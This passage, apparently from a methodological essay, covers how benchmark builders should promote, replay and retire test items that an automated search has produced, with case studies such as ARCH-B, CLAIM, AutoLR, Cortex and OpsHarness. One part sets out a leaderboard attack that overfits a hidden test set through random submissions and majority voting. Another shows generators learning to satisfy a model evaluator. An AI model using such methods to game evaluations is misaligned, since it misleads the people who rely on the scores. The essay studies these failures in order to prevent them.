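They also assume thousands of test takers. When a question has no real relation to ability, its measured item-total correlation still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n test takers. This is 0.03 for 1,000 people but 0.2 for 25 models, which is as large as the threshold. Running each model a hundred times doesn't solve this, because it only makes the results for the same 25 test takers more precise. A builder with only a few models is better off comparing their pass rates directly.

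### Cureton's tags

Choosing items by their results on a small group can make a worthless test look excellent, as Edward Cureton showed in his 1950 paper *Validity, Reliability and Baloney*. For each of 29 students whose grades he knew, he shook 85 tags, threw them on a table and noted which ones landed with their numbered side up. Each tag served as a test item that the student passed or failed by chance. Cureton then kept the 24 tags that best distinguished students with good grades from the others. The same 29 students' scores on those 24 tags correlated with their grades at 0.82.

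This is about what luck should produce. With 29 students, the correlation between a meaningless item and the grades has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The 24 strongest correlations out of 85, ignoring their sign, average about 0.30. If the items are related to each other only through the grades, and the negative ones count in reverse, the total score's correlation with the grades is

24 × 0.30 / √(24 + 24 × 23 × 0.30²) ≈ 0.84.

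Keeping only items with a positive correlation would give about 0.75.

Cross-validation solves this problem by choosing the items on one set of results and measuring their quality on another. If Cureton had thrown his 24 tags again for each student, the expected correlation would have been zero. Two years earlier, Albert Kurtz had reported a real case. A scoring key for the Rorschach inkblot test, built on 80 managers of insurance agencies, sorted 79 of them correctly into successful and unsuccessful. On 41 other managers, its correlation with success was 0.02.

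For a benchmark, this means the builder can't use the same runs both to choose which items to promote and to show that those items are good. Showing that they are good requires fresh runs, preferably on fresh models.

### How many runs does a pilot need?

Suppose a loop returns 1,000 candidate items. Of these, 100 discriminate between a strong model, which solves them 90% of the time, and a weak one, which solves them 30% of the time. Each model solves the other 900 half the time. The builder runs each model once on every item and promotes those that the strong model passes and the weak one fails. A discriminating item is promoted with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and any other item with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On average, the builder therefore promotes 63 discriminating items and 225 others, so only 22% of the 288 promoted items discriminate.

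The table shows what happens with more runs.

| Rule | Model answers needed | Genuine items promoted | Others promoted | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong passes, weak fails, one run | 2,000 | 63 | 225 | 22% |
| The same result in two independent runs | 4,000 | 40 | 56 | 41% |
| The same result in three | 6,000 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Ten runs, strong passes at least five more than weak | 20,000 | 81 | 19 | 81% |
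| Three runs with any lead for the strong model, then the ten-run rule on fresh runs | 14,000 | 74 | 6 | 92% |

Requiring the same result on every run raises the share of genuine items among those kept, but it rejects most of the genuine items, because even a genuine item often fails at least one run. With three runs, 75 of the 100 genuine items are lost. Counting successes over ten runs keeps many more genuine items and makes them a much larger share of the set. The last rule needs fewer runs than testing every candidate ten times, because only about 400 candidates reach the second stage. It also raises the share of genuine items further, but loses a few more of them.

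The number of runs needed depends on how rare genuine items are. If half of the 1,000 candidates were genuine, a single run would be enough to select a set that is 72% genuine. A builder who doesn't know the proportion should assume that genuine items are rare, because the search has already favoured items that scored well by luck.

The calculation also shows why the rule must be written before the builder sees the results. Suppose the builder looks at the single-run results, thinks some promising items were unlucky, and gives every failed item a second try. The chance of promotion rises from 63% to 86% for genuine items and from 25% to 44% for the others, and the genuine share of promoted items falls from 22% to 18%. A second try is fine if the written rule includes it, because the builder can then work out its effect beforehand and set a stricter threshold to compensate. But if the builder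 decides on it only after seeing the results, the error rate is unknown.

When a weak model passes an item that a strong model fails, it can be a sign that the answer key is wrong, which more runs won't reveal. Suppose the strong model answers four-option questions correctly 90% of the time and the weak one 30%, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If the key is right, the weak model will match it and the strong model won't 3% of the time. If the key is wrong, this will happen about 23% of the time. If 5% of all items have wrong keys, then 28% of the items that only the weak model passes in a single run will have wrong keys.

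That is high enough to justify a human check but too low for automatic rejection. Some valid items, such as the Inverse Scaling Prize task that redefined π, also show the pattern.

### Two recent pipelines

ARCH-B, a benchmark of four-option questions about buildings, follows most of the six steps. One type of question shows a floor plan and asks which of four photographs belongs to the same building. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) generated 2,200 candidate questions, 200 for each of 11 types, and had four models attempt them. The 1,013 questions that at most two models answered correctly went to manual review.

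Two researchers reviewed every question that went into the benchmark. They could answer it first, and they didn't see which options the models had chosen while judging it. They accepted a question only if they found a single correct answer and agreed that a person could solve it. In the end, 354 questions remained.

Questions that fewer screening models had solved were less likely to survive review and final selection. The final set contains 22% of the questions that no model had solved, 30% of those that one had solved and 40% of those that two had solved. This fits the earlier finding that failure screens collect broken items. However, the reviewers knew how many models had solved each question, which may have made them more suspicious of the hard ones, and balancing the question types also affected the selection. The 1,187 easier questions did not require review, so their fault rate is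 unknown.

The published figures also suggest that luck played a part in the screening. The four screening models had given a total of 565 correct answers on the 354 final questions. When three of the four later took the finished benchmark, they gave 645. Changes in prompts or image sizes could explain some of the rise, but scores would also be expected to rise after choosing questions that the models had just failed. Testing the four models a second time on the 1,013 questions would have taken about 4,000 answers and shown which questions they failed consistently. The screening did measure more than luck, since other models scored 29% on the questions that no screening model had solved and 59% on those that two had solved.

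Review of this kind is probably the most valuable check in the pipeline, but it depends on who the reviewers are. People recruited online scored only 35% on ARCH-B, where guessing gives 25%. They had no training in architecture and little reason to try hard, so the score doesn't show that the questions are faulty, but it does show that "a person can solve it" here means someone who can read a section drawing can solve it.

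In contrast, CLAIM, a system that writes English questions for American schools, uses a model for every check. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model drafts each question and then looks for flaws in its own draft, for example by trying every listed answer in the blank. A commercial model-based evaluator then scores the result against more than 100 criteria, and questions that score above 0.85 pass. In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 questions passed.

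CLAIM puts three rejected questions into each new prompt, with the evaluator's explanation of what was wrong, alongside three accepted ones. It also turns the evaluator's corrections into rules, 44,844 of them by the final run, and adds ten relevant ones to each prompt. This is a sensible way to improve a generator, but a pilot whose results go back to the generator becomes another round of the search. The evaluator's verdict is then part of the fitness, so the 97.8% measures how well the system has learned to satisfy this evaluator.

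Chen, Lin and colleagues tested this by having three models from other developers rescore 390 of the questions without seeing the original verdicts. Agreement on which questions should pass was barely better than chance, with a kappa of about 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a second evaluator rejected 2.2% of questions, as the original one did, a kappa of 0.13 would mean that it rejected only about 15% of the questions the original rejected. The three models agreed no better with each other, so the low agreement isn't due only to the original evaluator.

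Fill-in-the-blank questions caused the most problems. Their answer key has to list every acceptable answer, and rules that stopped the generator from listing too many made it leave out correct ones. Four rounds of revision increased the number of rules from about 15 to 42, but these questions still passed less often than multiple-choice ones. No students took any of the questions, although exam boards regard such a trial as essential. Even a small trial would show whether the 2.2% that failed were worse than the rest.

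### Promotion on a single run

Before promoting a test item, a benchmark builder must decide whether a noisy improvement is real enough to keep. AutoLR makes the same kind of decision when it promotes changes to a recommender system, as does Cortex when it promotes instructions for a coding agent.

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a program that proposes, codes and tests changes to the recommendations in a NetEase gaming app. The program adopts a change if it raises the offline score by more than a threshold without harming certain protected measures, and later changes must beat the new version. The program can raise the threshold when the scores are noisy, but this option was off in the set-up that Zhang and colleagues audited, so a single lucky run could be enough for promotion.

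The audit describes a "KEEP ratchet", in which a falsely promoted change becomes the baseline for everything that follows, and the record shows a series of improvements whether or not the system got better. The audit covers 1,586 completed tests and roughly 70 promotions, but we can't tell from it how many promotions were false, because the program rarely ran the same version twice.

Assuming a threshold of 0.001, 4.7% of the changes in one part of the app and 8.5% in the other crossed it. The middle half of all measured changes spanned about 0.0012 in both parts. If every change had been worthless and this spread were only noise around zero, roughly 13–14% would have crossed the threshold. The true noise is probably smaller, since some of the spread must come from real differences. Still, the promotion rates alone are not evidence that most promoted changes were real improvements. Nine live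 tests with users are better evidence, and all showed gains, but engineers had picked the changes for those tests, and the surviving records don't link them to particular promotions.

An item loop has the same ratchet if promoted items serve as parents or as examples in the next prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a program that hasn't measured its own noise should promote nothing until it has repeated some runs. They haven't tested this rule, but it takes little extra work and is hard to argue with. AutoLR can also store a promising change without making it the new baseline, which is a useful alternative to keeping or discarding it. A benchmark builder could similarly hold borderline items for a later pilot without letting them influence the generator.

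### Testing the gate with planted items

A builder can test a promotion rule on items whose correct verdict is already known. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, did this with instructions for the coding agent Claude Code. The instructions included rules, which load automatically when the agent reads certain files, and skills, which are short guides the agent can choose to open.

Cortex first screens a new instruction by running the agent twice with it and twice without it on tasks the agent has been failing. Instructions that pass go to a longer trial, with three runs each way on every task. Cortex keeps an instruction only if it wins at least two more runs than it loses, no task loses more than one of its three runs, and the agent received the text. Any task that passed every time before must also still pass every time, but Cortex repeats the comparison before rejecting an instruction for failing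 only this condition. A script applies these rules, so the model that wrote the instruction plays no part in the decision.

Giampieri planted 20 useless instructions, 5 harmful ones and 4 that were known to help. Cortex kept 2 of the 4 helpful instructions and none of the other 25. The gate seems strict but safe at first sight.

Giampieri gives details that make this result less reassuring. All 20 useless instructions were skills that the agent never opened. The script rejected 12 for this reason and reached no verdict on the other 8. Two of the harmful instructions were also skills that the agent never opened. The other three were rules and did load, but Cortex tried them on tasks that mostly failed anyway, where harm could hardly show. One of them broke a task that had passed without it, and the script still reached no verdict, because no task in that screen could have shown a gain. The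 experiment therefore showed that Cortex doesn't keep text that the agent never reads, but not whether it can recognise harmful text.

Ten of the planted instructions showed a gain in their screen even though the agent had never opened them, so only chance could have produced these gains. Nine of the ten gains came from a single run on a single task. A gate based only on the gain would have let all ten instructions through to the longer trial.

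A benchmark builder could run the same experiment with planted bad items. The main lesson from Cortex is that each planted item has to reach the check that should catch it. For example, a stair problem with an absurd key, such as −5, wouldn't test the human reviewers. Both models will fail it, so a rule that requires the strong model to succeed will remove it before any reviewer sees it. A better choice is an item whose wrong key matches the answer the strong model is known to give, like the 63. Other useful plants are a question with a missing condition, one with two defensible answers, and an old question with new names and numbers. The builder should also plant known good items to see how many the rule wrongly rejects. The reviewers mustn't know which items are planted, and the builder must remove them all before freezing the set.

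Waiting for natural faults to turn up would take too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example about testing model graders in which 2% of the pieces of work are defective. An ordinary sample of 100 pieces contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The builder needs a fairly large number of planted items. If none of 20 get through, the true rate of planted items getting through could still be as high as 17%, by the usual 95% interval. To bring this limit below 5%, the builder needs about 72 planted items, none of which get through, and a separate set for each kind of fault.

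The share of planted wrong keys that get through is an estimate of c in the identity θ = πc/f, from Guo's study of failure screens. If 5% of all candidates have wrong keys, 10% of all candidates are promoted, and 20% of the planted wrong keys get through, then 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 10% of the promoted items have wrong keys. The true share is probably higher, because the builder can only plant faults they have thought of, and the faults that a search finds may be subtler.

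### Freezing and retiring

After promotion, the builder has to stop making improvements. Parikh and García del Castillo y López publish ARCH-B as a fixed version, and any correction or removal will appear in a change log and a new version. They also publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so anyone running the test can detect whether the image has changed at its source.

Retiring items needs a written rule as much as promoting them does, because the complaints that prompt retirement are one-sided. Developers look closely at the items their models fail, but have little reason to report an item that accepts a bad answer. If a builder removes only the items that draw complaints, scores will rise and the lenient items will stay. Checking a random sample of passed items as well as the failed ones would avoid this.

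An item that every current model solves no longer helps to rank them, but it could still reveal that a future model has lost a skill. The builder can leave it out of the ranking and keep running it instead of retiring it. Cortex applies similar caution to old instructions. It deletes one only if the agent used it during the test and did no worse without it. If the agent never used it, Cortex keeps it because the test provided no evidence about its value.

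### What promotion rules cost

Any rule strict enough to stop bad items also rejects good ones. The three-run rule in the worked pilot rejected three-quarters of the genuine items, and Cortex rejected half of the instructions known to help. For a benchmark, this loss is usually acceptable, because the generator can write more candidates for a few cents each and a faulty item can mislead everyone who uses the test. The loss is harder to accept when items are expensive, as in research-level mathematics.

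The rejected items also differ from the accepted ones, which is harder to correct. In one of its runs, Cortex tried an instruction about handling money that covered a whole folder of code. It won five runs and lost none, but incomplete records for seven runs prevented a verdict. Instead of repeating the trial, the agent running the search dropped the instruction and wrote narrower ones that named individual files. These passed every check because the trial tasks happened to involve those files. In 30 attempts at new money tasks, they never loaded. Giampieri points out that the rule could not have revealed this, because it judges an instruction only on tasks the system already has.

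Item statistics can narrow a benchmark in much the same way. Suppose that a test has 90 algebra items and 10 geometry items, that skill in one is unrelated to skill in the other, and that every item correlates 0.5 with the skill it tests. An algebra item's correlation with the rest of the test will be about 0.49 and a geometry item's about 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 then removes every geometry item, although those items measure geometry as well as the others measure algebra. Models' skills are usually related, so the real effect is milder, but it always works against the subjects with the fewest items. The remedy is to calculate the correlation within each subject and set a minimum number of items for each. ARCH-B took a step in this direction by starting with 200 candidates for each question type, but review and screening left some types with more than twice as many questions as others.

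A pilot also can't show whether an item that none of its models solve is broken or just too hard for them. An item that is too hard now may be useful in the benchmark a year later. If an independent check confirms the answer key, the builder can store the item without promoting it and pilot it again when a stronger model comes out.

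## What does held-out replay catch, and what does it miss?

Held-out replay gives the builder fresh evidence about the promoted items, which the pilot can't provide because its results were used to select them. The builder freezes the items, runs them under conditions that no earlier step used, and reports how far their difficulty and discrimination have shrunk. The figures should cover every promoted item, because dropping the ones that did badly is another selection and will again make the rest look better than they are.

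The gap between the models' scores can shrink a lot on replay. In the worked pilot of 1,000 candidates, the single-run rule promoted 288 items that the strong model passed and the weak one failed, so the strong model scored 100% on them and the weak one 0%. Only 63 of the 288 really discriminate between the models. On fresh runs the strong model would score about 59% and the weak one about 46%, so the gap would fall from 100 points to about 13.

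### What has to be new

A replay removes only the errors that change between runs. If the second run uses the same models, judge and answer key, chance errors change but lasting faults remain, so the drop in score measures only how much luck inflated the first score.

The stair problem, with its incorrect key of 63, would keep its full score if the stronger model repeated its mistake. New models that correctly answered 26 would be marked wrong, making the problem look difficult. Only a separate count of the ways to climb the stairs would show that the key is wrong.

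In *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads a bug report and writes a test, and another revises the code until the test passes. The system admits a test if it fails on the buggy code. Rerunning an admitted test on the same code would normally produce the same failure, whether the test checks for the bug or for something nobody asked for. The researchers therefore also ran the tests on a correct repair. Before training, the test writer produced a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code only 22.2% of the time. Using its tests as feedback lowered the share of successful repairs from 61.2% to 57.3%.

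Each source of error needs something different to be new.

| Source of error | What must be new | Sign that the error was there |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling luck | Samples from the same models | Difficulty or discrimination falls |
| Quirk of a loop model | Models unrelated to those in the loop | The item is hard, or separates models, only inside the loop |
| Judge bias | A different judge, preferably checked against people | Verdicts change on the same responses |
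| Wrong key | An independent key check by a program or a person | The check gives a different answer |
| Shift in what is tested | Human review of the content | Reviewers name a different skill from the intended one |

Jarmak similarly argues that coding benchmarks need separate controls for tasks that don't match the intended work, solutions the system has already seen, and tests that accept wrong answers.

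A builder learns most by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the gap between strong and weak models was 40 points in the pilot. With new samples from the same models it is 28, so luck accounted for about 12 points. With new models of similar strength it is 20, so about 8 more depended on the particular models, though this estimate is rougher because no two models are exactly equally strong. If 15 points remain after someone checks the answer keys and removes the faulty items, wrong keys contributed about 5. The judge is the easiest part to replace, since a new one can regrade saved responses without any new runs.

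### When a second run makes the set worse

A replay can also do harm. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates have wrong keys and every model run on them counts as a failure. The other 950 are sound, and the model fails each of them 30% of the time. A builder who keeps only the failures has the 50 broken items and about 285 sound ones, so 15% are broken. To guard against luck, the builder runs these again and keeps those that fail a second time. About 86 sound items are left, and 37% of the set is broken. After a third run, the share is 66%. In general, after k runs it is

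50 / (50 + 950 × 0.3^k).

The extra runs remove items that met the difficulty rule by luck, as the builder intended. Here, though, those are the sound items, because models fail the broken ones every time. A replay that repeats the difficulty rule therefore screens more strictly for failure and keeps the broken items.

If the builder uses the replay only to measure, keeping all 335 items and recording the second result, the share of broken items stays at 15%. The measured failure rate falls from 100% to about 40%. This corrects for luck but still overstates how hard the questions are, because the failure rate on sound items is only 30%.

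Real pools are less extreme, and in Guo's measured enrichment curve many wrong labels also dropped out as the screens became stricter. Some sound items are so hard that the model fails them on every run. If 50 of the 950 sound items always fail and the rest fail 26% of the time, broken items make up 43% of those that fail all three runs, and that share can never exceed half, however many runs are added.

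By the same arithmetic, repeated failure is a useful warning that an item's key may be wrong. After three runs, about 76 items have failed every time, and 50 of those have wrong keys. Checking those 76 finds every broken item with less than a quarter of the work of checking all 335. Items that keep failing should go to a key checker before anyone promotes them.

Repeating a discrimination rule instead would remove these 50 items, because the strong model fails them too.

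### How a held-out set wears out

If the results of a replay guide the next round, the replay becomes part of the search and its held-out models become loop models. A pilot also becomes part of the search if its results go back to the generator.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how quickly this can happen with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation. The 500 strongest then voted on each label. The vote matched the labels more than 63% of the time on both sets, even though no method can predict coin flips better than chance.

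The selection explains the size of the illusion. By luck alone, each chosen attribute has a correlation of about 0.015 with the labels in the holdout. That is negligible for one attribute, but combining 500 gives an expected accuracy of Φ(0.015 × √500), or about 63%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes, the holdout could no longer give a fair estimate of the combination's accuracy.

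Dwork and colleagues' remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The program sets a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget for how many disagreements between the two sets it will reveal.
2. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
3. The program calculates the average on both sets and compares the difference with the tolerance, adding random noise to the comparison.
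4. If the difference is within the noisy tolerance, the program returns the training-set average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout average with noise added and reduces the budget by one.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is close to the true population average, however the analyst chooses the questions. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but much faster with the number of disagreements revealed.

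The version with a proven guarantee needs far more data than an item search could supply. To answer 100 questions to within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, allowing for ten disagreements, the theorem's formula requires about 14 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proven settings for direct use. They used looser settings in their experiment, and the method still prevented the false 63%. But in a test of whether an item works on other models, the held-out examples are models, and a builder may have twenty.

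A simpler argument in the same paper is more useful at this scale. After k yes-or-no verdicts, the generator could have responded to at most 2^k different histories. Suppose a faulty batch chosen in advance would pass the replay with probability 0.1%. After five verdicts, the probability that the next faulty batch passes is at most 32 times that, or 3.2%. After ten, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

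The risk is lower if the loop stops at the first yes. Every earlier verdict was then a no, so there is only one possible history, and five attempts raise the chance of a false pass to at most 0.5%. This limit no longer holds if the generator also learns which items failed, because a list of failures carries much more information than a single no.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, dealt with the same problem on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors submit predictions, see their score on part of a hidden test set, and try again. The Ladder limits what they can learn from each score:

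1. The leaderboard starts without a best score.
2. For each submission, a program calculates the error on the hidden labels.
3. If the error is lower than the previous best by more than a fixed step, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that step.
4. Otherwise, the program shows the previous best again.

With high probability, the published best score stays close to the true error of the best submission so far, even if competitors adapt every submission to earlier results. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the bound on the score's inaccuracy by only about a quarter, whereas an attacker on an ordinary leaderboard could make the inaccuracy grow about tenfold. The guarantee covers only the best score, since most submissions never receive an accurate score of their own.

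The attack needs no knowledge of the subject. The competitor submits lists of random answers, keeps those that happen to get more than half right, and takes a majority vote among them. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The vote scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. A generator that combines features of items that scored slightly better by luck could produce similarly misleading scores without anyone trying to cheat.

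An item loop should report a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets this margin automatically from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Such a margin would have made it harder for a lucky run to get through the ratchet in AutoLR.

Running several searches in parallel weakens the protection that held-out replay gives. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the held-out data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor uses, and with the inverse cube of the permitted error. If four branches of a search each received their own feedback, they would need about four times as much held-out data as one branch. Halving the permitted error would require about eight times as much data.

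### Reuse that did little harm

In practice, researchers have reused some test sets for years with less damage than this theory allows. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection methods as closely as they could. ImageNet-V2, on which Guo tested the enrichment curve, came from this work. Classifiers scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and gains on the old images carried over to the new ones. The latest models did not lose the most, as they should have if years of tuning to the old test sets had caused the drop. Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores across many Kaggle competitions and found little serious overfitting.

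Blum and Hardt also found little sign of overfitting when they reran 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a competition to predict the quality of photographs. The top fifty submissions did slightly worse on the public part of the test set than on the private part, which is the opposite of overfitting, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The Ladder changed the top ten only slightly because there was little overfitting to correct. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already more or less following the Ladder.

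This is good evidence that reusing a test set doesn't always ruin it, but I wouldn't assume the same is true of item search without checking.

In these competitions, people adapted models to thousands of fixed images, whereas an item search adapts items to a handful of fixed models. A 75% success rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points when measured on 10,000 independent images, but about 14 points when measured on ten independent models with one attempt each. The item search therefore has far more chance variation to exploit.

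Kaggle competitors also had a reason to avoid overfitting the public leaderboard, because the private data decides the final ranking. A generator is rewarded only for its fitness. The best submissions in the photograph competition were also closely related and made similar mistakes, so a large number of submissions may have amounted to far fewer independent tries. An evolutionary search that keeps its candidates diverse would lose some of this protection against overfitting.

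The new image sets also tested whether progress carried over to similar images. They weren't designed to find wrong answer keys, and models can keep their ranking even when many of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong.

### A gate that redraws its cases

Regularly replacing the held-out cases is one way to slow their loss of usefulness from repeated use. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, do this in OpsHarness, a system that helps an AI agent find the causes of faults in software services. OpsHarness evolves the agent's instructions and tools rather than test items, but it also has to select which candidates to promote.

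After a batch of diagnoses, a language model proposes changes based on the successes and failures. Each change must pass two tests. On the cases that inspired it, the change must improve accuracy or reduce cost, without lowering accuracy or raising cost by more than about 5%. On a separate set of held-out cases, it only has to stay within the same 5% limits. OpsHarness redraws the held-out set before each round of changes, balancing it by fault type and time of occurrence.

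Huang, Lyu and colleagues ran the system through twelve successive batches with each of four models. In the last batch, average accuracy was 0.83 with verification, 0.33 without it and 0.43 when the system didn't evolve, so evolving without verification was worse than not evolving. In one case, repeated mistakes on network faults led to an instruction to give network signals more weight. The instruction helped on the cases that had prompted it but made the agent misdiagnose processor and memory faults it had previously got right.

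That strongly supports a held-out gate, but the gate doesn't stay entirely independent of the changes it tests. If a change fails, OpsHarness sends it back with the failing cases as new examples and allows up to three rounds of revision. OpsHarness redraws the held-out cases before each round of changes, but apparently not before each revision, so a revised change may be tested on cases that helped to shape it. On average, accepted changes took 1.7 attempts, and the gates rejected 37% of all proposals.

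The second gate is also easy to pass. If random variation is symmetric, a change with no effect on accuracy will show no measured loss at least half the time. With three independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once is at least about 88%. The gate is therefore better at stopping harmful changes than useless ones. That may be acceptable for an agent's instructions, particularly since the first gate requires an improvement, but a benchmark needs evidence that an item discriminates, not just that it does no harm.

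Huang, Lyu and colleagues also kept the most recent 20% of cases for a final test, on which the system reached 59.0% with evolution and 41.4% without it. A benchmark builder could similarly use a changing set of models as a gate and reserve others for a single final replay. But OpsHarness can draw from hundreds of past faults, while a builder who draws three models at a time from a pool of ten must reuse some by the fourth round.

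Reports should make clear which stage each number comes from. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), another system that revises an agent's tools, separates three kinds of evidence: comparisons made during development, later use, and independent held-out assessment. A benchmark report that did the same would give the search, pilot and replay scores separately.

### Held-out models with common ancestors

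In Phang and colleagues' experiments, some held-out models shared a pretrained model with the loop models. Even held-out models that don't may have learned from much of the same web text as the loop models. If a popular website contains a mistake, both groups may repeat it.

Adding more such models helps little. If the errors of n models on an item have a correlation of ρ between every pair, the average of their results is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With ρ = 0.5, for example, ten models are as precise as 1.8 independent ones, and twenty are as precise as 1.9. The correlation will vary between subjects.

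A stricter approach holds out all of one developer's models at a time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) does this when predicting scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from scores on software repairs. It uses 34 models from 10 developers, fits the relationship without one developer's models, and tests the prediction on them. A benchmark builder could likewise repeat the item selection, leaving out each developer's models in turn. If removing one developer's models greatly changes which items are chosen, the original selection probably depended on something particular to those models.

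By this standard, MetaBench-Harness chose its held-out models well, since none of the three came from the developers of its two loop models. But using different developers removes only direct ancestry between the models, not the web text they share. Tao and colleagues recognise this limit in their repair system, where the agent that writes the tests never sees the other agent's work, but both can still misread a bug report in the same way.

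Where possible, at least one part of the replay should not rely on a language model. A program that counts the climbs doesn't repeat a website's mistakes, though the person or model who wrote it can still misread the question. When no such program exists, a person with the right expertise has to answer the question without seeing the answer key or the models' answers.

### When new models outrun the old ones

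Even a replay on unrelated models shows only how the items work on models about as strong as the ones tested. People mainly use benchmarks to measure the next generation of models, which no replay can include.

Research on benchmark prediction methods gives some idea of how well selections transfer. These methods run a new model on a few items and use earlier models' results to estimate its score on the rest. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Guanhua Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. The simple approach of choosing items at random and fitting a regression to predict the missing results beat most of them. Careful selection therefore added little, even before the models changed.

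All the methods depended on the new model being similar to the earlier ones. When it was stronger, they became much less accurate, and few beat the model's average score on a random sample of items. A new method that corrects this average using the predictions beat it consistently, but only modestly. The result doesn't transfer directly to evolved benchmarks, because these methods select items to estimate a score, not to be hard or to separate models. It still suggests caution when using current models to decide which items will be informative about future ones.

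Many evaluations wouldn't reveal the problem. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) chooses its source models from across the whole range of scores and tests its predictions on the others, so most test models score between a weaker and a stronger source model. This is reasonable for estimating the scores of ordinary models, but it provides little evidence about a model that beats them all. The paper also checks whether a method chooses the same items when the random seed or the source models change, and item search could use the same check. Two unrelated selections of 100 items from a pool of 1,000 would share about ten by chance, so a builder would want a much larger overlap.

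Sound items can also lose their value quickly. By the discrimination formula, an item with a = 3 separates the solve rates of models one unit below and one unit above its difficulty by 90 percentage points. Later models two and three units above its difficulty both solve it more than 99% of the time, so their solve rates differ by only about 0.2 points. With a = 0.5, the gap is 24 points for the first pair and 9 for the later pair. A search that rewards discrimination between today's models therefore tends to choose items that will soon stop separating new ones, unless it also includes items at a range of higher difficulties.

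A builder can estimate how well items will hold up on future models by running the search with only models released before a certain date, then replaying the items on newer and stronger ones. If the items separate the newer models much less well, the builder has a rough idea of how soon the benchmark will need replacing. The check is imperfect because the next advance may differ from the last. On some inverse-scaling tasks, for example, scores fell as models grew but rose again in even larger models.

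Retiring the items that new models solve also raises the share of broken items among those still used for ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 300 items, 15 of them (5%) with wrong answer keys. A new generation of models solves 80% of the sound items, and the builder retires those from the ranking. That leaves 57 sound items and 15 broken ones, so 21% of the active set is now broken. Because retiring solved items selects again for items that models fail, the builder should have the remaining keys rechecked before treating low scores on those items as a sign of difficulty.
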